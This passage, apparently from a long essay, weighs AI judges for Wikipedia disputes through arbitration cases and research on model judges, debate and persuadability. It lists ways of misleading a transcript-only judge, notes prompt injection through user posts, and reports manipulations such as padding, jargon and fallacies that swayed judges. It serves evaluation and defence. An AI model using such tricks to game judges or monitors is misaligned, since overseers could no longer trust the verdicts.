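The Committee had heard four cases about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict since 2008 when it took up a fifth. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) reports that the case closed on 23 January 2025. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports that six of the eight editors barred from the topic were pro-Palestinian and two were pro-Israel. The misconduct included repeated reverting, personal insults, misrepresenting sources, and closing a debate unilaterally to lock in a change.

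The six-to-two split is not evidence of bias without a separate measure of how each side behaved. The arbitrators disagreed about at least one of the eight editors. Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, reported that they voted 8–6 against banning a pro-Israel editor from the whole site. They gave him a suspended ban instead, which a complaint in the following year could have triggered.

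The case also created a "balanced editing restriction". An editor under it may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to pages about the conflict, counting only articles, drafts and their talk pages. Administrators can impose it on someone who focuses too much on the topic, even if that person has broken no other rule, so they can limit one-sided editing without proving bad faith.

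The restriction is easy to get around. Someone who wants to make 60 edits about the conflict needs at least 120 elsewhere, which could all be spelling corrections. The restriction also treats a historian of the Middle East who edits only what they know about in the same way as a propagandist.

Editors on both sides have also organised away from Wikipedia. In early 2024 the Committee banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign, after finding that one of them had directed others to edit particular articles. In April 2025 it banned two more editors from the site for misconduct off the site, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). The Committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a Wikipedia channel on the Discord chat server of Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group.

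Only people with at least 500 edits and 30 days' experience may edit articles about the conflict. The Jerusalem Post reported that, in another ruling on off-site organising, the Committee accused editors of encouraging others to game that requirement. An edit count is a weak test of good faith, since a newcomer can reach 500 with trivial edits such as adding commas.

Some critics thought the Committee had been too slow or too weak. One blogger wrote that it was both unwilling and unable to stop organised propagandists. But experience did not always protect editors in this topic from sanctions. JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict* describes how administrators indefinitely barred one who had made more than 54,000 edits.

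The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism and supports Israel. It has its own dispute with Wikipedia, whose editors decided in June 2024 that it was an unreliable source on Israel and Zionism. The ADL's March 2025 report, *Editing for Hate*, accused about 30 editors of coordinating to slant articles against Israel. Its October 2026 report, *Damage Done*, also complained that nobody had reviewed the work of editors who had been banned.

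Israel National News (2026), in *ADL: Wikipedia fails to fix distortions on Israel, Hamas, and Oct. 7*, reported the ADL's estimate that the coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%. The ADL still identified 19 accounts that were shaping these articles, 11 of them new to its list. It also found that 91% of one banned editor's work on six prominent articles remained. At least two of the 19 accounts had edited each of 229 articles, and one of the 11 new accounts had made the latest edit on about six in ten of them.

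These figures show that the Committee banned editors without changing the text, as its rules require, but not that the text is biased. Accurate work survives too, so the 91% survival rate means little without the rate for other editors on the same pages. Having made the latest edit to an article is also weak evidence of bias, because that edit may be as small as a corrected comma, and people who edit a subject every day will often have made it.

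The ADL's specific examples are more useful because readers can check them. In one, three days after the October 7 attacks, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses from the main Hamas article, which was getting almost a million views a day, to a separate page that far fewer people read. Editors often split long articles, so the important question is whether the main article kept a fair summary.

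*Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (November 2026) is a reply from Tech for Palestine, the group whose chat server the dossier had described. The group traced each ADL claim to the edits and sources it cited and concluded that none of the claims held up. It argued that the ADL had found no false facts or antisemitic content, and that the ADL's own data linked the group to only 260 edits in eight months, none of them to the core articles on the conflict. It also listed 17 pro-Israel efforts to influence Wikipedia since 2001.

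Both groups are parties to the dispute. Tech for Palestine's reply does not fully answer the accusation, because an article can break NPOV's rule on proportion even if every sentence in it is true. But the ADL would need to show that reliable sources give more weight to the material it wants restored, which it cannot do by counting edits. An independent reader would have to compare the articles with the published literature, preferably without knowing who wrote which sentence.

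### Larry Sanger's public recruiting

Sanger recruited in public. He submitted his proposed project for approval on a Friday in June 2026, and the ban came on Monday. Over that weekend, according to Bandler, he posted on social media that editors were discussing the proposal and linked to the discussion. Editors also objected to an interview he gave on an Indian podcast. In it, he urged people who wanted to challenge what he sees as anti-Hindu bias to join Wikipedia and his project and "learn how to play the game".

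A member of the Arbitration Committee closed the discussion at the incidents board, writing that editors generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed off the site and was not there to build an encyclopedia. The member added that many editors thought Sanger was calling for people to expose editors' identities.

Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, defended the ban in Techdirt. Wikipedia's discussions are supposed to be equally open to all editors. Inviting one person's followers changes who takes part, and other editors can't examine such invitations as they can examine edits. Gustafson also pointed out that administrators routinely block people for canvassing, so editors had not invented the offence for Sanger.

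Sanger replied that he had not told his followers to take his side or even to take part, and that no rule forbids mentioning a discussion on social media. He called the accusation about exposing editors' identities a "harmful lie". He had argued that certain high-ranking Wikipedians should have to disclose who they are, but he opposed anyone else exposing an editor. He complained that there had been no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge.

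Whether Sanger canvassed depends on his intent, which is hard to know. The likely effect of his post is easier to judge. If most of his followers share his views, posting a link could tilt the discussion even if he didn't ask them to do anything. The podcast is weaker evidence of canvassing, because asking people to join a project long term is different from asking them to vote this week.

The finding that he was "not here to build" an encyclopedia is harder to defend against the charge of judging content. Anyone who wants to rewrite Wikipedia's rules on neutrality will look destructive to people who think the rules are good. His complaint about the process applies to everyone reported to the incidents board, where the same people can make an accusation, argue for it and count towards the consensus. An AI judge that measured support for a ban by counting comments would have the same weakness.

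### Accusations of using a language model

The Signpost reviewed 1,339 noticeboard discussions from late 2025 and reported a large increase in disputes about language models. A significant share of the conduct complaints at the incidents board involved misuse of a model or an accusation of misuse. Using a model was not in itself against policy at the time.

Some of the harm was real. The community banned one editor after finding fictitious references in their work, and another was warned for generating text at a high rate without checking it enough. Anyone could look for the references, and failing to check the text would have been a fault even if the editor had typed it by hand, so the evidence in these cases did not depend on guessing who or what had written the words.

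Other cases were about the accusation itself. In one, an editor complained of being hounded by people who kept saying that the editor used a language model. The editor did use one, which was allowed, but had repeatedly denied it, and most participants held the denials against the editor. The harassment complaint was meant as a defence, but it drew attention to the lie.

Another editor, who was trying to learn many rules at once, used a language model to defend themselves against a complaint about a list of city council members. This annoyed many of the participants. An experienced editor might have written an equally polished reply without help. Someone who wants to win a dispute with a newcomer can therefore shift the discussion from what the newcomer wrote to how they wrote it.

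Accusing someone of using AI to write their comments is an effective way to attack them because it takes no effort and is almost impossible to disprove, since people will deny it whether or not it is true. But a person can also flood a discussion with generated text and then call anyone who objects uncivil. A judge can avoid both problems by checking whether a comment's sources exist and whether it answers the previous comment, and by considering authorship only if someone has lied about it.

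### How seven methods mislead a judge

The cases suggest seven methods that could mislead an AI judge that sees only a transcript, meaning the text of one discussion and the participants' names.

| Method | Misleading signal | Can the judge detect it from the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated voices | Several people seem to agree independently | Rarely; the planning happens elsewhere |
| Sockpuppets | One person looks like several | Sometimes, from similar wording, but with many false alarms |
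| Misused sources | A citation looks like proof | Usually not, without opening the source |
| Civil point-of-view pushing | Each comment is polite and within the rules | Only if the transcript covers a long period |
| Exhausting an opponent | Silence looks like agreement | Partly; repetition is visible, but the reason for the silence isn't |
| Provoking incivility | The ruder person looks like the disruptive one | Only if the provocation happened in the same discussion |
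| Accusing an opponent of disruption | Repeated complaints look like evidence | Often, by checking what the accuser offers in support |

Wikipedia's best evidence of coordinated voices and sockpuppets has come from outside the discussions. Leaked emails exposed the mailing list, and tracing a sockpuppet often requires technical records. Grisel notes that in a case involving the Church of Scientology, the Committee blocked all edits from the Church's internet addresses. Writing style is becoming a less reliable clue, because one person can ask a language model for several different styles, and strangers who use the same model may sound alike.

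A judge that only has to assess arguments can protect itself from organised manipulation by considering each argument once, however many people repeat it. This doesn't help a judge that has to decide whether a community agrees, because then the number of separate people matters.

An AI judge that can open an article's sources could catch misused ones by comparing every citation with the page cited, which volunteers rarely have time to do for a long article. It could not check citations to books that nobody has digitised. Detecting that an editor has left out the best sources takes more work than checking the ones still in the article, because the judge has to search for what is missing.

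Civil point-of-view pushing can mislead the people who allege it as well as those who judge it. The ADL describes a quieter style of editing in which people undo changes, hedge factual claims and rebuild articles so slowly that no single edit attracts attention. It considers these techniques easier to defend under Wikipedia's rules. That may be accurate, but the same description fits an editor who has learned the rules and is following them. If both breaking and following the rules count as evidence of bad faith, an accused editor has no way to show innocence.

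A judge therefore needs evidence that could count for or against an editor. It could apply the same-standard test to several months of the editor's work. Colin might reject an engineer's book because the author worked for the cable manufacturer, yet readily accept the maintenance chief's memoir. If he were equally strict with both, that would count in his favour. A transcript of one discussion is usually too short for this comparison.

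Exhausting an opponent works because answering takes time. Of the 1,339 discussions in The Signpost's review, 74 ran to more than about 25 kilobytes, or roughly 4,000 words. An editor with a job and a family may give up long before such a discussion ends, leaving the other side with the last word. The transcript shows that Colin pasted the same passage thirty times and that Marta answered it the first time, but not whether she later stopped because she was persuaded or because she was tired, so an AI judge shouldn't treat her silence as a concession.

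Provocation is harder to detect because it often happens elsewhere. During the Gamergate case, which concerned articles about a controversy over video games and harassment, some editors wanted the Committee to excuse rude behaviour on Wikipedia if it responded to harassment on other sites. White said this was difficult because arbitrators had to establish who was behind accounts they didn't control. A judge shown only the reply would see someone lose their temper for no apparent reason.

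People may not look at the relevant evidence even when all of it is available. In one discussion that The Signpost described, an editor with 28 edits complained that an editor with 200,000 had reverted them, seemingly for no reason, and called this "vandalism". Wikipedia reserves that word for deliberate damage, and almost everyone who replied scolded the newcomer for using it. Eventually a couple of people looked at the reverts, and the veteran received some rebukes and advice to think harder before reverting others. An AI judge could reduce this risk by reading the disputed edits before reading any comments about the person who complained.

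## Tests of language models on community rules and argument quality

Reading the disputed edits first helps only if the judge can tell a good edit from a bad one. Researchers have tested language models on a small part of that skill, recognising wording that breaks Wikipedia's neutrality policy (NPOV).

### Detecting biased wording

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes its test sentences from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. The corpus's compilers went through 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 and kept changes that editors had justified on grounds of neutrality. Each entry pairs the text before the change, which counts as biased, with the text after it, which counts as neutral. The corpus covers only wording, such as praise or loaded terms, so judging an entry doesn't require checking a source.

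The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium to each label 300 sentences, half of them biased and half neutral. They gave each model three sets of instructions: a short prompt with no definition of neutrality, the principles of Wikipedia's policy, and a version of those principles that focused on wording. They tested each set with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic, which made 18 combinations and produced 5,358 usable answers.

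The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. No set of instructions significantly changed any model's accuracy. GPT-4 had the best result, 64%, after the team added 20 examples with reasons that the model had written itself. That figure comes from about 90 sentences, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 54% to 74%.

The comparison can't show that giving a model the rules is useless, because the short prompt also mentioned the NPOV policy by name and the models had trained on Wikipedia. Pasting in the policy added little to whatever they had already learned about it.

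The models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased. Its accuracy was only about 54%, which implies that it flagged roughly 87% of the biased sentences and 79% of the neutral ones. Mistral Medium more often mistook biased sentences for neutral ones, while GPT-4's errors were about evenly divided. An operator who switched from GPT-3.5 to Mistral Medium would therefore be judging contributors much more leniently under the same rules.

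All three models did best when a sentence contained a telltale word such as "brilliant". Relying on such words misled them when a sentence only reported somebody else's opinion. One sentence stated, correctly, that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 treated the insult as Wikipedia's own. GPT-3.5 flagged a description of Lehi, a Zionist paramilitary group, because it contained the word "Zionist". A judge that relied on charged words would make most of its wrongful exclusions on heated subjects, where accurate writing often uses them.

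Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. The corpus counts a sentence as neutral because one editor left it that way. In one entry, an editor changed a claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to say that it "treats" them. The new version is labelled neutral, although it is more favourable to the clinic. The researchers did not have a panel of Wikipedia editors judge the same sentences for comparison. The task is hard for outsiders, since crowdworkers in an earlier study that the researchers cite found the biased word in an edit only 37% of the time.

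### Rewriting biased wording

Ashkinaze and colleagues then told GPT-4 that 200 sentences were biased and asked it to fix them. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Excluding common words such as "the", it made about 14 word changes per sentence, compared with about 4 by the editors. GPT-4 mostly added words, while the editors mostly deleted them.

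One of the sentences began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and gave as the reason, in broken English, that people there thought it was out of date. The editor removed only "Unfortunately". When the researchers had GPT-4 criticise the sentence before rewriting it, GPT-4 also removed that word, but it changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and replaced the explanation with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". The new version is smoother but omits the residents' view that the language is out of date.

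Telling GPT-4 to change as few words as possible helped a little. When it rewrote sentences directly, without the criticism step, the instruction raised the share of its removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%. It also lowered the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made, from 77% to 67%. If an operator used such a judge to trim contributions instead of rejecting them whole, then on these figures at least half of what it removed would be text that an editor would have left alone.

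Even so, when 147 crowdworkers compared pairs of rewrites without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as the more neutral about 70% of the time. GPT-4 had also tidied the grammar, which may have swayed them. Crowdworkers resemble Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, so their preference doesn't show that the model applied the policy as the community does.

### Newer models and changing rules

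Ashkinaze and colleagues first posted their study in 2024 and published it in conference proceedings in May 2026. They used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, and several newer generations of models have appeared since. The 64% therefore reflects what models could do almost three years ago, and a current model might do much better.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a set of 2,000 comments and the rules of four imaginary sites. A comment was acceptable unless the rules forbade it. The shopping site banned all insults, while the esports chat banned insults about gender but allowed most others. When GPT-4.1 flagged a comment, it was right 72% of the time under the shopping site's rules but only 51% of the time under the esports chat's. The researchers suggest that models react to how offensive a comment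 sounds, even when the rules allow it.

That may be true, but part of the drop could also come from the esports rules forbidding much less. Fewer comments break them, which by itself makes flags less reliable. The labels are also questionable, because three language models produced them and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. Two of those models were also tested, so the scores partly measure how well models agree with one another.

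*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles on a five-point scale, with neutrality defined on the basis of NPOV. When the researchers varied the prompt and the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and about 4% switched between positive and negative. So the ratings don't depend much on the prompt or the definition, though a stable rating can still be wrong. Neither of these newer tests shows how much a 2026 model would improve on 64%.

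### Rules given as a prompt

Moderation researchers use the term "policy-as-prompt" for writing rules into a model's instructions and having the model apply them. This lets an operator change the policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining the model. OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard model for this use, and the model's output includes an explanation of each decision.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that written rules leave too much undecided for a model to moderate from them alone. The same words mean different things in different communities, and their meaning shifts as norms change. Moderators discuss difficult cases to decide what a rule requires, and members can challenge those decisions through appeals. Little of this appears in the rules that an operator pastes into a prompt.

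Wikipedia's guideline on disruptive editing, for example, doesn't specify how many days count as the "extended time" that makes editing tendentious. Most editors would probably count Colin's three months of weekly reverts. They might disagree about someone who posted heavily for two weeks, or once a month for two years, and they would argue from similar cases they remembered. An operator could add past cases to the prompt, but would have to decide which were good precedents, and the next dispute would differ from all of them. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) found a related difficulty in interviews with 16 editors who used language models. Making a model's output fit Wikipedia's norms took unwritten knowledge that newcomers often lacked.

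The company that built the model also sets instructions, which are supposed to take priority over the operator's prompt. A general instruction to avoid offensive content might therefore override a site's rule permitting insults, and the site's moderators might never see that instruction. People who post on the site can also try to slip instructions to the model into their posts.

Neumann and colleagues offer arguments but no experiment of their own. Their concern that a model may misunderstand a community's language is about accuracy, which a tester can measure and a developer may be able to fix. They also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist the people who can. That argument would stand even if the model were always right. Finally, they predict that volunteers who stop applying the rules will lose the expertise they need to revise them, and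 may start rewording rules to suit the model. This is plausible, but it would take years of observation to confirm.

### Cases that divide moderators

If experienced moderators read the same rule and reach opposite decisions, the rule evidently hasn't settled the matter. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on Reddit, using the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, the site's separate communities. The logs contained 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content over five years. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions on it.

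About one in seven decisions belonged to a disputed case, and nearly half of those were in cases involving a bot. One bot removed a comment because its racism filter included "europoor", which the writer had used as a joke about themselves. Two accusations that depend on the person's intent, trolling and arriving in a group from another subreddit to disrupt a discussion, were more common in disputed cases than in clear ones.

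The researchers tested six models on 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed. Within both the disputed and undisputed groups, moderators had ultimately approved as many cases as they had removed. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to predict the final decision. The score averages a model's performance on approvals and removals, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

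| Model | Undisputed, people only | People disagreed | Disputed, with a bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The models did no better than chance on disputes between people. They did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed cases, probably because a person correcting a crude keyword filter usually has an obvious reason.

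The models weren't good at the clear cases either. They were given only the comment, while a moderator could also read the thread and look up the author. Moderators removed one comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", though nothing in it shows why. About 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test included such comments, no judge could have predicted the moderators' decisions on them from the text alone.

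Alipour and colleagues conclude that more capable models may not solve the problem, because disputed cases are intrinsically harder. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the text of a comment is often not enough to judge it. A model that also had the thread and the author's history might do considerably better, and this test can't rule that out.

The test also treats the last decision as the correct one. When one moderator overruled another, the one who prevailed had been moderating for 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting novices, but junior moderators may also be reluctant to reverse a senior colleague. If so, the model's task was partly to guess who had the higher rank. It is impossible to tell from the log whether moderators prevailed because of their competence or their standing, and the same problem arises with the Arbitration Committee's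 leniency towards prominent editors.

Even if the labels were perfect, a judge could score high overall and still do poorly on disputed cases. Suppose one case in seven is disputed, and a developer compares two judges with these invented accuracies.

| | Clear cases | Disputed cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 97% | 50% | 90.3% |
| Judge B | 92% | 75% | 89.6% |

The developer would choose Judge A for its higher overall score, although it does no better than chance on the disputed cases. This would be a serious mistake, because those are the cases that need a judge. If an operator sent Judge A only disputed cases, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%.

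### Rating the quality of arguments

A judge could avoid some of these difficulties by judging only how good an argument is. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared how models and people judge the logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality of arguments about 20 topics. For each of 13,952 pairs, a crowdworker had already picked the better argument or called it a tie. Twelve models that anyone can download, mostly from 2024, were then given the same task.

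Llama-70B with three examples did best, matching the crowdworker's answer 53% of the time. Random answers matched 36% of the time, and always choosing the first argument matched 47%.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. Ocampo and colleagues report 0.49 for Llama-70B, which they call moderate. But their calculation gives 0.29 for random answers and 0.43 for always choosing the first argument, although the formula should give about zero for both. The crowdworkers chose the first argument in about 47% of pairs, the second in 40%, and a tie in 13%. If Llama-70B used the three answers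 about as often, luck would produce 40% agreement. Its agreement would then exceed luck by 0.13 out of a possible 0.60, a weak kappa of about 0.2.

The models were much more consistent than accurate. Their answers varied across three runs in fewer than 8% of cases. Two of the models tended to pick the second argument whatever it was, and repeating the question would never reveal this error.

Llama-70B did equally well on all three kinds of quality, including dialectical quality, which matters most for disruption. However, the test presented each argument without any surrounding discussion, so it could not show whether a model would mark down an argument that someone kept repeating.

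### When the human raters disagree

Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second one would have agreed. Llama-70B's 53% is close to human performance if two people would agree 55% of the time, but far below it if they would agree 90% of the time.

The lower figure is plausible, even for experts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators read 180 pairs of legal arguments, with both arguments in each pair supporting the same side, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. The AI judges in the study consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither expert rated it lowest. The AI judges were evidently responding to something the experts didn't value, but it is hard to call that a mistake when the experts agreed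 with each other only slightly more often than chance.

Because raters disagree, "human-level" agreement is also easier for a model to reach than it sounds. Suppose 70% of qualified people would prefer the first argument in every pair of a test, and the label for each pair comes from one of them picked at random. A second random person would match the label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gave the majority's answer would match it 70% of the time, more often than a typical person, but it could never score much above that however well it understood the arguments.

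*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used far better human ratings. They covered 631 opening speeches, each about 600 words long, for debates on controversial topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems put together the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

The researchers tested 23 models by replacing one person in a pair of human raters with a model and checking whether agreement fell. For some models it did not fall, and with Qwen-72B it rose. They also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the average of all 15 raters, a fairer test because one person's quirks hardly affect the average. Larger models generally did better, although o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did poorly.

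A model can rank speeches in the same order as people do but score some of them much lower. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. A cutoff of 2.5 would therefore exclude the typical GPT-2 speech under Qwen-72B's scores but not under the human ones. An operator who uses such scores to exclude contributions has to check that the model's scores match people's, as well as its ranking.

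The strongest judges also preferred speeches written by GPT-4.1 to those of the expert debaters. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so those speeches may have been better. But they were also neatly organised into paragraphs, with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the debaters' speeches were transcripts of people talking. Earlier research has found that AI judges favour polished style and that models can favour text they wrote themselves. On a talk page, a preference for polish would help an editor who runs every comment through a language model and hurt a newcomer whose writing is less polished.

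Opening speeches contain no replies, so this test also doesn't measure how well anyone answers an objection. Experiments in which judges give verdicts on full debates come closer to measuring this.

The amount of human disagreement is useful information for anyone testing an AI judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and all five chose the same label about a quarter of the time. On those turns, an AI judge matched them 93% of the time when it had two options, but only 63% on a finer scale. Its performance depended heavily on how far the people agreed. A developer who tested a judge only on unanimous cases would overestimate its accuracy. Using only split cases would penalize the judge for failing to predict the result of a close vote.

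Keeping every rater's answer avoids both problems, because the tester can then check whether the judge is less confident when raters are divided. If 8 of 15 raters would exclude a comment and the judge is 95% confident that it should be excluded, the judge is badly overconfident even though its answer matches the majority's. A tester who kept only the majority's answer would count that exclusion as correct.

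## Controlled experiments on judges of debate

In a debate experiment, the judge reads the whole exchange, including the replies, which ratings of single speeches leave out. The researchers control who speaks, what each side knows and which tricks it uses.

### When a debate helps the judge

Researchers had mixed results with debate in 2024, as Carro and colleagues recount. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped people and weaker models answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly (*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*).

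Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges of the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. In one pair, American policy in the 1970s either limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judge picked a statement, read the debate and picked again.

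Each of the 507 human judges saw only one exchange, in one of five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, people picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. A change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

This is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. The debate group also started ten points lower, and people who start at 41% and reconsider at random will drift towards 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small. However, another 127 or so people read the debates before discussing them with others, and their score rose from 52.0% to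 63.0% after reading. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .118), but it doesn't depend on a low starting point.

AI judges usually knew the answer already, so debate had less room to help them.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
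| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma, a very small model, fell to the level of random guessing.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debates moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may partly reflect obedience, because the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint, though it also told them to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons.

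Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by always accepting.)

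In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked much less and treated the objection as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the editors who scolded a newcomer over the word "vandalism" made the same mistake by not checking the edits.

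Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so nearly all of the improvement came from one independent objection.

### Polish and the advocate's skill

An objection helps only if the judge can tell a sound one from one that merely sounds good. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had the same evidence. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later turns to use one of four manipulations:

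- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they heard first
- extra length
- logical fallacies
- technical-sounding jargon

They applied each manipulation to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, to separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

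The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant on its own. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer version included an extra supporting reason, and some people may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

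Before people saw the manipulated debates, the researchers had six language models judge each one. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote each of the others until it passed. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. But training a debater also reinforces whatever sways its judge, so this screening makes the result more relevant to judge hacking.

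People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that side spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only one order for each story, so the two percentages come from different pairs of stories. The innocent suspects in the second pair may have looked guiltier.

Of the people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than everyone else (48% against 63%). But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and someone who has already rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

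AI judges respond to skilled advocacy too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, so that neither verdict counted as correct. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges (some of them the same model on different settings) decided the cases. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference. For a pair of advocates, they measured the judge's persuadability as

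p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75 out of 100, p₂ is 50 divided by 200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the strongest won 63% to over 90% of the time.

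A low persuadability score did not always mean good judgement. GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting seemed the least persuadable judge, but this was because it answered almost at random. Swapping the order of the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts.

For the other judges, swapping the order changed between 11% and 38% of verdicts. The researchers argue that this goes well beyond ordinary noise for almost every model, but for some models that is doubtful. Without any arguments, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 89% of the time. At that rate, two runs could differ in up to 20% of cases, more than the 11% that changed when the order was swapped. The evidence of an order effect is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher thinking setting. It gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so noise of that size could explain a change in at most 6% of cases, but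 swapping the order changed 18%.

On a talk page, this sensitivity would favour an editor who writes well or uses a better language model. But an experienced editor may write persuasively because they understand the policies, so a judge will sometimes be right to follow the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis found some sign that AI judges respond to content. Advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case won slightly more often than copies of themselves that hadn't.

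### Pressure after the verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested what happens when somebody disputes a verdict, as Colin did for three months after the request for comment closed. Nine models each performed 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic, unsafe or written by AI. After the first verdict, a challenger argued for the opposite one for up to ten turns.

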